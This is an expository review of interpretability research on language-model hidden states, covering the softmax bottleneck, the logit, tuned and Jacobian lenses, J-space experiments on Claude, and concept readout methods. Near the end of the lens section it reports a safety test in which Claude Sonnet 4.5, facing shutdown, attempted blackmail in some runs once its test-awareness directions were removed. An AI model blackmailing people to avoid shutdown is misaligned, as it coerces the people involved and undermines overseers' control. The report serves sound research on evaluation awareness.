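The bottleneck restricts how a model can rank the whole vocabulary much more than it restricts which token can come first. The model with three tokens and one dimension can produce only two of the six possible rankings. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) gives the general count of rankings a model can produce, a result that dates from 1967. A model with GPT-2's dimensions can produce roughly 10^5,100 of the more than 10^214,000 possible rankings.

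Almost all of the missing rankings differ only in how they order tokens that nobody would want to see next. For the top of the list, there is an instructive construction. Give each token i its own number tᵢ and the row (tᵢ, tᵢ²). The logit is then a quadratic in tᵢ, and choosing h = (2t_k, −1) gives

logit(i) = 2t_k tᵢ − tᵢ² = t_k² − (tᵢ − t_k)²

This is highest for token k, so two dimensions are enough to make any token the most likely, for a vocabulary of any size. Changing the length of h then adjusts that token's probability. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, to any desired precision.

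Longer rows of powers, up to tᵢ^d, extend this result to groups of tokens. A polynomial needs two powers for each peak, so d dimensions are enough to let any d/2 tokens tie for the highest score. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) cites a classical theorem showing that no arrangement of token vectors can do this for all larger groups once the vocabulary exceeds d + 1 tokens. For GPT-2, the limit is any 384 tokens. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) finds nearly the same relationship for search systems, which need 2k + 1 dimensions to separate any k documents from the rest.

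Nobody would train a model with rows like these, since the 768th power of most numbers is extremely large or small. Basri and Jacobs (2026) give a more relevant result in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*. They ask how many of the most likely tokens, m, can have accurate probabilities at once. They prove a lower bound, which shows that even a random unembedding matrix achieves this for rather large m, and an upper bound on m for any trained matrix. Experiments on random and trained matrices support the theory.

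The king-and-woman example therefore seems to be a special case. It requires four rows in an exact geometric relation, which is easy to avoid with hundreds of dimensions. The remaining errors should mostly concern less likely tokens, which top-k and top-p sampling usually discard. Those methods fail when a bad token has a higher probability than a good one, because any cut-off that removes the bad token also removes the good one. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) shows how to use the unembedding matrix to identify which tokens the bottleneck may have affected.

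### The same bottleneck during training

Even if the right hidden state exists, the model has to learn to produce it. Each training step starts with a correction for every logit, and these corrections pass back through the unembedding matrix to reach the layers below. Godey and Artzi argue that the bottleneck impairs training at this step. They report that in GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen3 and two other model families, the output layer removes 95 to 99 percent of the norm, or length, of the vector of corrections.

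The figure makes the loss seem larger than it is. The surviving and lost parts are at right angles, so their lengths add up to more than 100 percent of the original. If the lost part has 95 percent of the original length, the surviving part still has 31 percent, and if the lost part has 99 percent, the surviving part has 14 percent. Also, no change in the hidden state could have produced the logit changes in the lost part.

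Godey and Artzi's experiment with an artificial language is more convincing. Each text was a single symbol repeated, so the model only had to copy. The model had 576 dimensions, far more than the two it needed. It learned the task with 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it mostly wrote the wrong ones. No learning rate they tried fixed this. Even with 131,072 symbols, each one should have appeared about 300 times in the training text.

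They also trained language models with 2 billion parameters that differed only in the width of the output layer. The widest, with 4,096 dimensions, learned 16 times faster than the narrowest, with 32. But no practical model uses a layer that narrow, and going from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions raised the average benchmark score by just 0.55 points. A narrow output layer also restricts which distributions the model can produce, so this experiment isolates the effect on training less well than the artificial language does.

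A follow-up by the same pair, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), adds a second output path that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. The final prediction mixes the two paths:

p = (1 − λ) · p(ordinary output) + λ · p(copy)

With full attention, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the copying path reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster and had an average benchmark score of 63.06, compared with 62.45 for the ordinary model. The copying path selects a position instead of a row of the unembedding matrix, so it would be worth testing on glitch tokens, whose weak rows may make them hard to repeat.

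### Directions that barely change the logits

The limits so far concern logits that no hidden state can produce. The reverse problem is that a hidden state can change considerably while the logits hardly move. The singular value decomposition W_U = U S Vᵀ, also used in the search for glitch tokens, identifies the directions where this happens. Moving the hidden state one unit along the k-th column of V moves the logit vector by a distance of Sₖ, so when Sₖ is close to zero, movement in that direction has almost no effect on the logits.

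Such directions can still affect the output through the rescaling step before the unembedding. Suppose the three rows are (1, 0.01), (−1, 0.02) and (0.2, −0.01), and the model rescales every hidden state to length 5:

| Hidden state | After rescaling | Logits | Top token's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (5, 0) | 5, −5, 1 | 98.2% |
| (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 3.04, −2.92, 0.56 | 92.1% |

The second coordinate adds almost nothing directly to any logit. But it takes up part of the fixed length, which shrinks the first coordinate and makes the model less confident without changing the ranking.

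Interpretability researchers have found "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 and several later models. These neurons have unusually large output weights, yet write mostly to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. Their main known function is to regulate the model's confidence. In layers before the output, attention and feed-forward networks can read these directions like any others, so the directions may also carry information unrelated to confidence. A fact stored there would be invisible to the logit lens but could still influence a later token.

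### A state that identifies the whole prompt

Hidden states keep almost all the information in the input. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026) prove that two different prompts almost never lead to the same hidden state at the last position. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' final states as a function of the model's weights. Every component of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume, which random weights have probability zero of falling in. One example of weights that give the two prompts different final states rules out the first case. Gradient descent cannot map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so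 the final states also remain different after training, with probability one.

The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, random starting weights and a finite number of training steps. It also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. So Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in practice. They compared the final states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and other models, and found none. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts, compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none.

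The SIPIT algorithm turns hidden states back into text. It tries candidate tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed hidden state, then does the same at each later position. It exactly recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2's hidden states, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. SIPIT needs the hidden state at every position. The last state alone also identifies the prompt in theory, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

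Identifying one 20-token prompt among all possible ones takes about 312 bits in GPT-2, but a single output token carries at most 15.6 bits. Most of this loss happens when the system picks a token. The full list of 50,257 logits would usually be enough to calculate the rescaled hidden state, because the logits give 50,257 equations in 768 unknowns.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe never fails because the information is missing. This is true of information about which tokens were in the prompt, but a state that identifies token 30001 need not represent the letters of "token", which are recorded in the tokenizer's vocabulary and not in the prompt. And if the state identifies the prompt, a powerful enough probe could compute almost any fact about the prompt from it, even if the model never computed that fact. Injectivity therefore makes it harder, if anything, to learn from a successful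 probe what a model represents.

### How much geometry explains

The dimension limit contributes very little to the failures described so far. Models that miscount letters can select every digit they need. Garcia improved character counting by retraining the digit rows without adding dimensions, so better-placed rows could fit in the existing dimensions.

Glitch tokens come closest to showing a limit in the output layer, since a token with a short row in the output matrix is hard to select. But the success of GlitchPatch suggests that the token's input vector usually matters more. Models can't write a seahorse emoji because Unicode doesn't have one, and a larger hidden state wouldn't change that, though the output layer's geometry may well explain why they write a fish instead.

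## The logit lens and the methods that followed it

Most of the evidence that late layers overwrite a count, and that a hidden state combines "seahorse" with "emoji", comes from the logit lens. Its readings are meaningful only if the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last one.

A model's intermediate layers need not represent information in a form that the logit lens can read. *interpreting GPT* describes an imaginary model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates its vectors. The rotation preserves all the information, but the lens would show gibberish before the last layer. This is less likely in real models because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which leaves a vector unchanged by default, and because training with weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

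The logit lens works much better on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it often fails on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and a small OPT model. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the OPT model, the lens's top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a plausible next token.

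The lens also favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its probabilities over many texts and compared them with the averages for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068 bits. So a digit may rank first in the lens's output in a counting test because the lens favours that digit at that layer, even if the model never computed it.

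### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned translation before the unembedding:

tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's coordinates into those of the last layer. The constant b_ℓ approximates what the skipped layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. Belrose and colleagues leave the model unchanged and fit A_ℓ and b_ℓ for each layer to make the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final one.

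The tuned lens predicted the final output better than the logit lens did in all the model families tested, with much less bias. A translator fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

A trained translator can add information that the hidden state lacks, just as a probe can memorise labels. Belrose and colleagues reduce this risk by fitting the translator to the model's output rather than to the correct answers, so training does not reward it for being more accurate than the model. But because it is trained to predict the last layer's output from a middle layer's hidden state, it can learn to predict results that the model computes only in later layers.

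*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that this happened in Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that the model answers with "red" after identifying Mars, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the first third of the layers, A_ℓ hardly changed the vectors, so the tuned lens's advantage there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text.

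### The Jacobian lens

The Anthropic team replaced the fitted translator with one they calculate from the model's own derivatives. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from a small change δ to the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final hidden states at that position and later ones. At position t′, the shift is approximately

shift ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) · δ

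The term in brackets is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. The entry in row i, column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final state changes with the j-th number in the middle state.

A Jacobian from a single prompt depends on how the model uses a concept in that prompt. The team wanted the typical effect, so they averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all prompts, all t and all t′ ≥ t

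They then apply this matrix to a hidden state and unembed the result:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

An invented model with two-number hidden states shows the difference. Its unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "soccer" and (0, 1) for "rugby", but its middle layer stores the two sports the other way round. The later layers swap the numbers, so J_ℓ does too. If the middle layer represents soccer as (0, 3), the scores before normalization are:

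| Lens | Vector it unembeds | Score of "soccer" | Score of "rugby" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| J-lens | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |

Each token also has a J-lens vector, which is its direction in the middle layer:

v = J_ℓᵀ u

Here u is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. For "soccer" in the example, v is (0, 1). *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) explains that a small step along v raises the token's average score faster than an equal step in any other direction. But the lens applies J_ℓ to the whole hidden state, which is much larger than a small step, so its reading is an extrapolation.

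*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects assessments of the paper by outside experts whom Anthropic invited. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explains why derivatives are less likely than a fitted translator to pick up what later layers compute. Suppose a number m in the hidden state is 1 when the text is about Mars and 0 otherwise, and a later layer adds "red" whenever m exceeds 0.5. A line fitted to these two cases has a slope of 1, so a fitted translator turns Mars into red. A tiny change to m at 0 or 1 has no effect on "red", so the derivative is 0. Real layers are smoother, so some of the later computation can still leak into the J-lens.

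The Anthropic team compared the lenses on six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known word that was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these words best in all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. Even a J-lens averaged over 10 prompts did better than the other two lenses. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which the tuned lens is trained to do.

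Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured lead to its inclusion of later positions. After "Michael Jordan", for example, a model may retrieve "basketball" well before it has any reason to write the word. In the first third of the layers, J-lens readings are mostly noise too, and the Anthropic team can't tell whether those layers contain nothing verbal or the lens fails to read them.

### The J-space and the rest of the hidden state

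The J-space consists of all positively weighted sums of a small number of J-lens vectors. The Anthropic team usually allows up to 25. Without a limit, such sums could generally reproduce any hidden state, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

The J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in hidden states, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Much of the remaining variance seems to concern grammar and bookkeeping. Variance understates the size of the J-space part because it measures squared length, so a component with 10 percent of the variance has about 32 percent of the length. Variance also doesn't measure how much a component affects the answer, so the team tested that separately.

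### What the model can report and hold in mind

In one test, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer. They then replaced the hidden state's component along the "Soccer" vector with an equally large one along the "Rugby" vector, and the model answered "Rugby".

A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that tends to make the model write a word, so this is partly true by construction. The researchers needed to know whether other directions for the same concept would work equally well. They recorded the hidden state after the request "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the resulting vector into a part built from 16 J-lens vectors, which held only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a remainder. After rescaling each part to the same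 size, they repeated the swap in 14 categories:

| Direction used for the swap | New item among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |

The remainder's effect fell to zero when the researchers also kept later layers from writing the new concept into the J-space. They found a similar split when they injected concepts and asked the model what it noticed.

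The model can also represent one thing while it writes another. The researchers asked it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the J-lens at several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones. In the last few layers, the lens showed the next piece of the copied sentence instead.

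Without any instruction, the target word almost never appeared in the J-lens. But mentioning a concept in the prompt made it appear nearly as often as telling the model to focus on it, so priming accounts for much of the instruction's effect. Telling the model not to think about the concept made it appear about as often, while calling it irrelevant made it appear less often.

### Unspoken steps in reasoning

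The most important experiments test whether the model reasons with these contents. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in the J-lens but in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" vector for "ant", the answer changed to "6". If the swap had only pushed the model towards saying a word, the answer would have been "ant", so this is better evidence than the soccer result.

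Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. To test whether the "ant" vector already contains some "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has.

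The team then averaged hidden states over prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways. The J-space part of this average changed the answer in 61 percent of 90 prompts, and the remainder changed it in 28 percent. When the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed, the remainder changed the answer in only 6 percent, so most of the remainder's effect had evidently passed through the J-space later in the network.

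The model can use the same vector to answer several kinds of question. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept was weak in the J-lens, as it was for number words. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in a form that doesn't match the number tokens.

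### Information the model uses without the J-space

Some processing bypasses the J-space. The team gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the hidden states at the question. The model then called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that interrupted the text. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, though the swap affected only some of them.

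Line breaks gave an even clearer contrast. Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps a count of the characters in a line, and Sonnet 4.5 can also wrap text at the right width. No number appeared in the J-lens while Sonnet 4.5 was wrapping text. When the researchers asked the model how long the line was, number tokens appeared and it answered "46". Moving the J-lens coordinates for the forties to the sixties changed that answer to "65" but did not move the line break.

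The model could therefore express a count that the lens had not shown, once a question called for it. A token's absence from the lens output is weak evidence that the information is missing, or even that the model couldn't report it.

### Removing the J-space

To remove the J-space, the researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens so that the deletion would not directly block the answer. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero.

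They also tested the model on 14 broader tasks. Its performance barely changed on sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. On translation, summarization, analogies and sonnet writing, it fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it could then read intermediate results back from the text.

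Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the lost abilities as "higher-order cognitive functions" and says that recalling simple facts doesn't involve the J-space. But TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, was among the tasks that fell below Haiku's level. Performance held up mostly on tasks that let the model choose from given options or copy from a passage, whereas many of the tasks where it dropped required the model to produce new words. Deleting directions tied to words could lower performance on the second group even if those tasks needed little reasoning. The exemption for likely next outputs protects the next token but not words the model would write later.

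### Objections and a partial reproduction

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many separate brain processes share a small pool of information. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the paper a landmark but list several differences from the brain. For example, the first draft did not show that information enters the J-space abruptly, as the theory requires, and 25 active items seemed too many for a workspace when human working memory holds three or four.

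The Anthropic team responded with new experiments. They blended the embeddings of two countries, A and B, in varying proportions:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

In early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from country B to country A as α rose from 0 to 1. From about 38 percent of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other. A second experiment showed that 25 active vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared anywhere in the J-lens at one time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these results suggest a limited capacity, but they doubt that the limits match those of humans.

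In another commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues from the research organisations Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities question whether the J-space is a single system. They accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. But the J-lens selects directions for their influence on output, so the wide influence of many of them doesn't show that they share a mechanism. The model's real workspace, if it has one, may also include concepts that the J-lens misses, which would make the capacity estimates too low.

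Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to reproduce the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a J-lens averaged over 25 prompts:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing the item the model names | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept while copying text | Moderate success |
| Finding intermediate words in multilingual prompts and misspellings | Reproduced |
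| Changing intermediate steps in two-step questions | Swapping the final answer worked better |
| Planned rhymes and multi-step arithmetic | Not reproduced |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold up and suggests that the failures may come from experimenter error, easy test questions or a weaker model. That is possible, but the evidence for unspoken reasoning steps transferred least well. Because France and Paris have related vectors, swapping the country can change the capital without any intermediate step. Anthropic's depth comparison is evidence against this explanation for Claude, but the Qwen result does not rule it out for Qwen.

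### Answers limited to tokens

All these lenses end with the unembedding matrix, so, like the model's output layer, they can only rank tokens, and some token comes first even when none fits. When a lens returns "fish" or "horse" for a state that represents a seahorse, it may be making the same substitution as the output layer.

Concepts without a token of their own appear in pieces or not at all. The J-lens showed "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries when Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a prompt injection, a hidden attempt to manipulate it. Extensions of the method can read longer phrases. The list of tokens also doesn't show how its entries relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could mean that a spider has eight legs, or that the model is considering three separate things.

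The lengths of the rows in the unembedding matrix also distort the results. A glitch token's short row lowers its score in the logit lens, as it does in the model's output, and the same problem affects its J-lens vector. Long rows raise scores. The Anthropic team found the English words "big" and "bigger" in the J-lens when Claude answered a Chinese question about the opposite of "small", and took this as a sign that the model works partly in English. Nanda warns that English tokens may simply have longer rows, which would make them rank higher.

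The concepts a J-lens can show depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens that each cover a whole phrase, and Nanda's group found tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence" in its J-lens when it read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing the hidden states away from these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme, but deleting these tokens' directions had little effect, so their role remains uncertain. Claude may have a similar state that its J-lens cannot show because no English token names it.

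### What a top-ranked token establishes

A token at the top of the J-lens shows that the hidden state points in a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later. It doesn't show that the model uses the concept in the current text. For example, "Spanish" appeared in the lens while the model continued the passage, but replacing it there changed nothing.

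An intervention can supply that missing evidence, especially if it changes the answer to a different word that follows from the new concept, as "ant" led to "6". The evidence is stronger if equally large changes in other directions don't produce that answer, and if the effect appears at the depth where the model should need the concept.

Interventions are harder to interpret when the model writes a long answer. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the researchers deleted directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, and the share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 percent. Nanda points out that the deletion may mainly stop the model from writing these words. Written reasoning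 that no longer mentions a test can then lead the model to a different decision, even if it still represents the scenario as fake.

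## Concepts that no single token names

The lenses described so far rank single tokens, but much of what a model represents takes several tokens to write. A tokenizer may split "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is related to north or east. Models still use such words correctly, so their layers must combine the pieces into a representation of the whole word.

### How layers join tokens into words

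In 2024, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues looked for these combined units in Llama-2-7B (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*). Earlier work had shown that models gather facts about a name at its last token, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state there, expecting it to carry "Star" as well. Instead, around layer 10, the probes became worse at identifying the preceding tokens and even the current one. The same happened with single words that take several tokens, such as "intermittent".

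They suggest that this fading marks an implicit vocabulary, a set of token sequences that the model treats as single units. They then searched ordinary text for other sequences that fade in the same way. In Llama-3-8B, whose vocabulary is four times as large as Llama 2's, the search found more phrases, such as "ugly workaround". It also missed many words that take several tokens, so its list is incomplete. "Erasure" is probably too strong a word, because hidden states almost always identify the whole prompt. Information about the earlier tokens is more likely still there, in a form that a linear probe can't read.

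*From Tokens to Words* (2024) traces the combined representation to the feed-forward networks, which supply it before it appears in the hidden state at the word's last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to find where the model joins the tokens. They found that Llama2-7B does this in layer 1, in two stages, and they found the same two stages in twelve models from eight families. The process took 5 to 10 layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position, and 1 to 5 in models with rotary encoding, a newer way of marking positions.

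### Words rebuilt from single letters

The joining also works on input that a model rarely sees in training. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, gave three models multiple-choice questions split into single characters. To see whether the models rebuilt the words, they compared each hidden state with the table of input embeddings:

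p = softmax(W_embed · h)

A normal token of the question counted as recovered at a layer if it appeared among the top five at any position. The ranges below cover four sets of questions:

| Model | Tokens recovered at the best layer | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 2.3–9.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 30.8–35.8 points |

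Llama recovered more words than Qwen but lost far more accuracy, so the best layer's score is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. How early the model recovers words seems to matter more. Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, whereas Llama recovered only about a quarter of them early and most of the rest much later. Within a model family, larger models recovered more words early and lost less accuracy.

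To test whether the models use the rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's direction from the hidden states at its letters, from a chosen layer through the last. Accuracy fell sharply when the subtraction began in an early layer but barely changed when it began in a late one. Starting earlier also alters more layers, which could explain part of the difference. To test how the models join letters into words, the researchers stopped the letters of each word from attending to one another in the first five layers. All three models then recovered fewer words.

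A model that can rebuild a word from single letters should have little trouble joining "sea" and "horse", so splitting the word into those two pieces is unlikely to cause the seahorse loops.

### Reading out "black hole"

A unit that combines several tokens is useful to the model but hard to read through a lens. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To complete it with "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. The J-lens, which scores tokens by a hidden state's average effect on later outputs, ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" doesn't identify the concept either, because "hole black" has the same sum.

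Anthropic's Template Lens avoids this by preparing a vector for every concept on a fixed list, so it can never find a concept that isn't on the list. Gong, Huang and Wang's method, Concept Lens, builds its candidates as it goes:

1. **Propose.** It takes tokens from different parts of the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens. It shows the model the original text plus one of these, such as "black", and asks it to complete the concept.
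2. **Derive.** It puts each candidate C into a fixed prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and then continues with "The capital of France is Paris." It collects the hidden states from that unrelated sentence, subtracts the usual hidden state at each position, and takes a weighted average.
3. **Score.** It compares the candidate's vector with the hidden state under study, after passing both through the J-lens matrix J.

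The last two steps amount to

v_C = Σₜ αₜ (hₜ(C) − μₜ)

score(C) = m · unit(norm(J v_C)) · norm(J h)

Here μₜ is the usual hidden state at position t, the weights αₜ add up to 1, "unit" rescales a vector to length 1, and m is a constant that puts concepts and tokens on the same scale. Ordinary tokens are ranked together with the concepts, and their rows in the unembedding matrix are also rescaled, so a long row gives no advantage.

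The test set had 2,400 unfinished sentences like the one about the black hole, each depending on an unnamed concept of two to four tokens. Concept Lens ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6 percent of the sentences, averaged over five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. It reached 54.5 percent with the R-lens, a variant of the J-lens designed to work better in early layers. Template Lens reached 21.7 percent. A concept counted as found if it ranked in the top ten at any of a range of middle layers. This criterion is generous, but random rankings almost never met it.

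### Why proposing is the weak step

The results with the J-lens show where most of the failures come from:

| Model | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten if supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 91.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 83.3% |

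The scoring step usually recognises the right concept when it is among the candidates, but more often than not it is missing. The difficulty starts with finding the first token. When Gong, Huang and Wang supplied the correct one along with the sentence, the models completed the concept 89.9 percent of the time. "Black" is a fairly good clue to "black hole", but a lens is unlikely to rank "n" highly when the concept is "northeastern". Template Lens also often lacks the right candidate, since its list of 38,400 concepts contained only 25.7 percent of the answers.

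The proposing step also takes the original sentence as input, so it can produce the right concept without using the hidden state. When the models proposed concepts from the text alone, their lists included the right one for 43.0 to 70.6 percent of the sentences. A concept's presence on the list is therefore no evidence that the hidden state represents it, and that evidence has to come from the score.

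Gong, Huang and Wang tested the score by swapping the hidden states of two paired sentences while keeping the candidates fixed. In Qwen3.6-27B, the right concept was in the top ten 68.9 percent of the time with its own sentence's hidden state and 3.6 percent of the time with the other sentence's, so the score evidently depends on the hidden state. A harder test used 37 pairs of concepts that begin with the same token, such as "black hole" and "black coffee". The method ranked the right concept above the other for both sentences in 19 to 26 of the pairs, depending on the model.

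The results also depend on wording. Rewriting a subset of the sentences as questions or instructions lowered the share of concepts in Qwen3-14B's top ten to between 0.3 and 4.2 percent. The model may not form the intended concept from these versions. It may not always form it from the original sentences either, so some of the misses may be correct readings of what the model represents.

### Split words and swapped concepts

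The right vector is known when a word is also a single token. Gong, Huang and Wang took 500 words that are single tokens in all five models and split each into two pieces, such as "air" and "port". They derived a vector from the pieces and compared it with the 500 words' own J-lens vectors. The closest match was the right word 98.0 to 99.8 percent of the time, compared with at most 66.8 percent for simpler combinations of the pieces. This is strong evidence that the derivation works, at least for words that are also single tokens.

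They also tested whether the vectors affect the model's answer. For each pair of sentences, they removed one concept's vector from the hidden states and added the other's. The answer that fits the new concept entered the ten most likely next tokens in 27.6 to 60.9 percent of trials. In 15.7 to 59.4 percent, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Random vectors of the same size did this in fewer than 2 percent of trials.

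The swap clearly has a specific effect. As with the J-lens swaps, it is less certain that the model reasons from the new concept, because a vector derived from "black hole" may already contain part of the representation of "event horizon".

### Asking a model to describe a hidden state

Other methods skip the ranking and produce a description in words. *Patchscopes* (2024) does this by copying a hidden state from one prompt into another designed to make the model describe it. For instance, researchers can take the hidden state at "broccoli" in "Here is a purple broccoli" and use it to replace the one at x in "The color of x is green or purple?" The model no longer has access to the first sentence, so if it answers "purple", that information must have come from the hidden state.

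The describing model often answers "green" when asked for the colour of the broccoli, even if the original sentence gave a different colour. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared objects that the model strongly associates with one colour with objects for which it has no clear preference. Across four models, the answer matched the original sentence less often for objects with a strong colour association, by 18.84 percent on average. The describing model's own associations with an object can outweigh the information in the hidden state.

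Their correction, BALOR, estimates those associations by asking the same question with the plain word "broccoli" in place of x. It then subtracts them:

corrected logits = (1 + α) · logits with the hidden state − α · logits with the plain word

Suppose the hidden state gives "green" a logit of 5 and "purple" a logit of 4, while the plain word gives them 5 and 2. With α = 1, the corrected logits are 5 for "green" and 6 for "purple". The correction produced relative improvements of up to 33 percent. "Green" isn't necessarily a false reading, though, because a hidden state for a purple broccoli may well also represent that broccoli is normally green. The correction brings out what is unusual about this one.

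### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, or NLAs, train the describing model for the job. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a few paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the hidden state. Both first practise on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then train together to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

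loss = average of ‖h − reconstructor(verbalizer(h))‖²

After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the hidden states, up from 30 to 40 percent after the practice stage.

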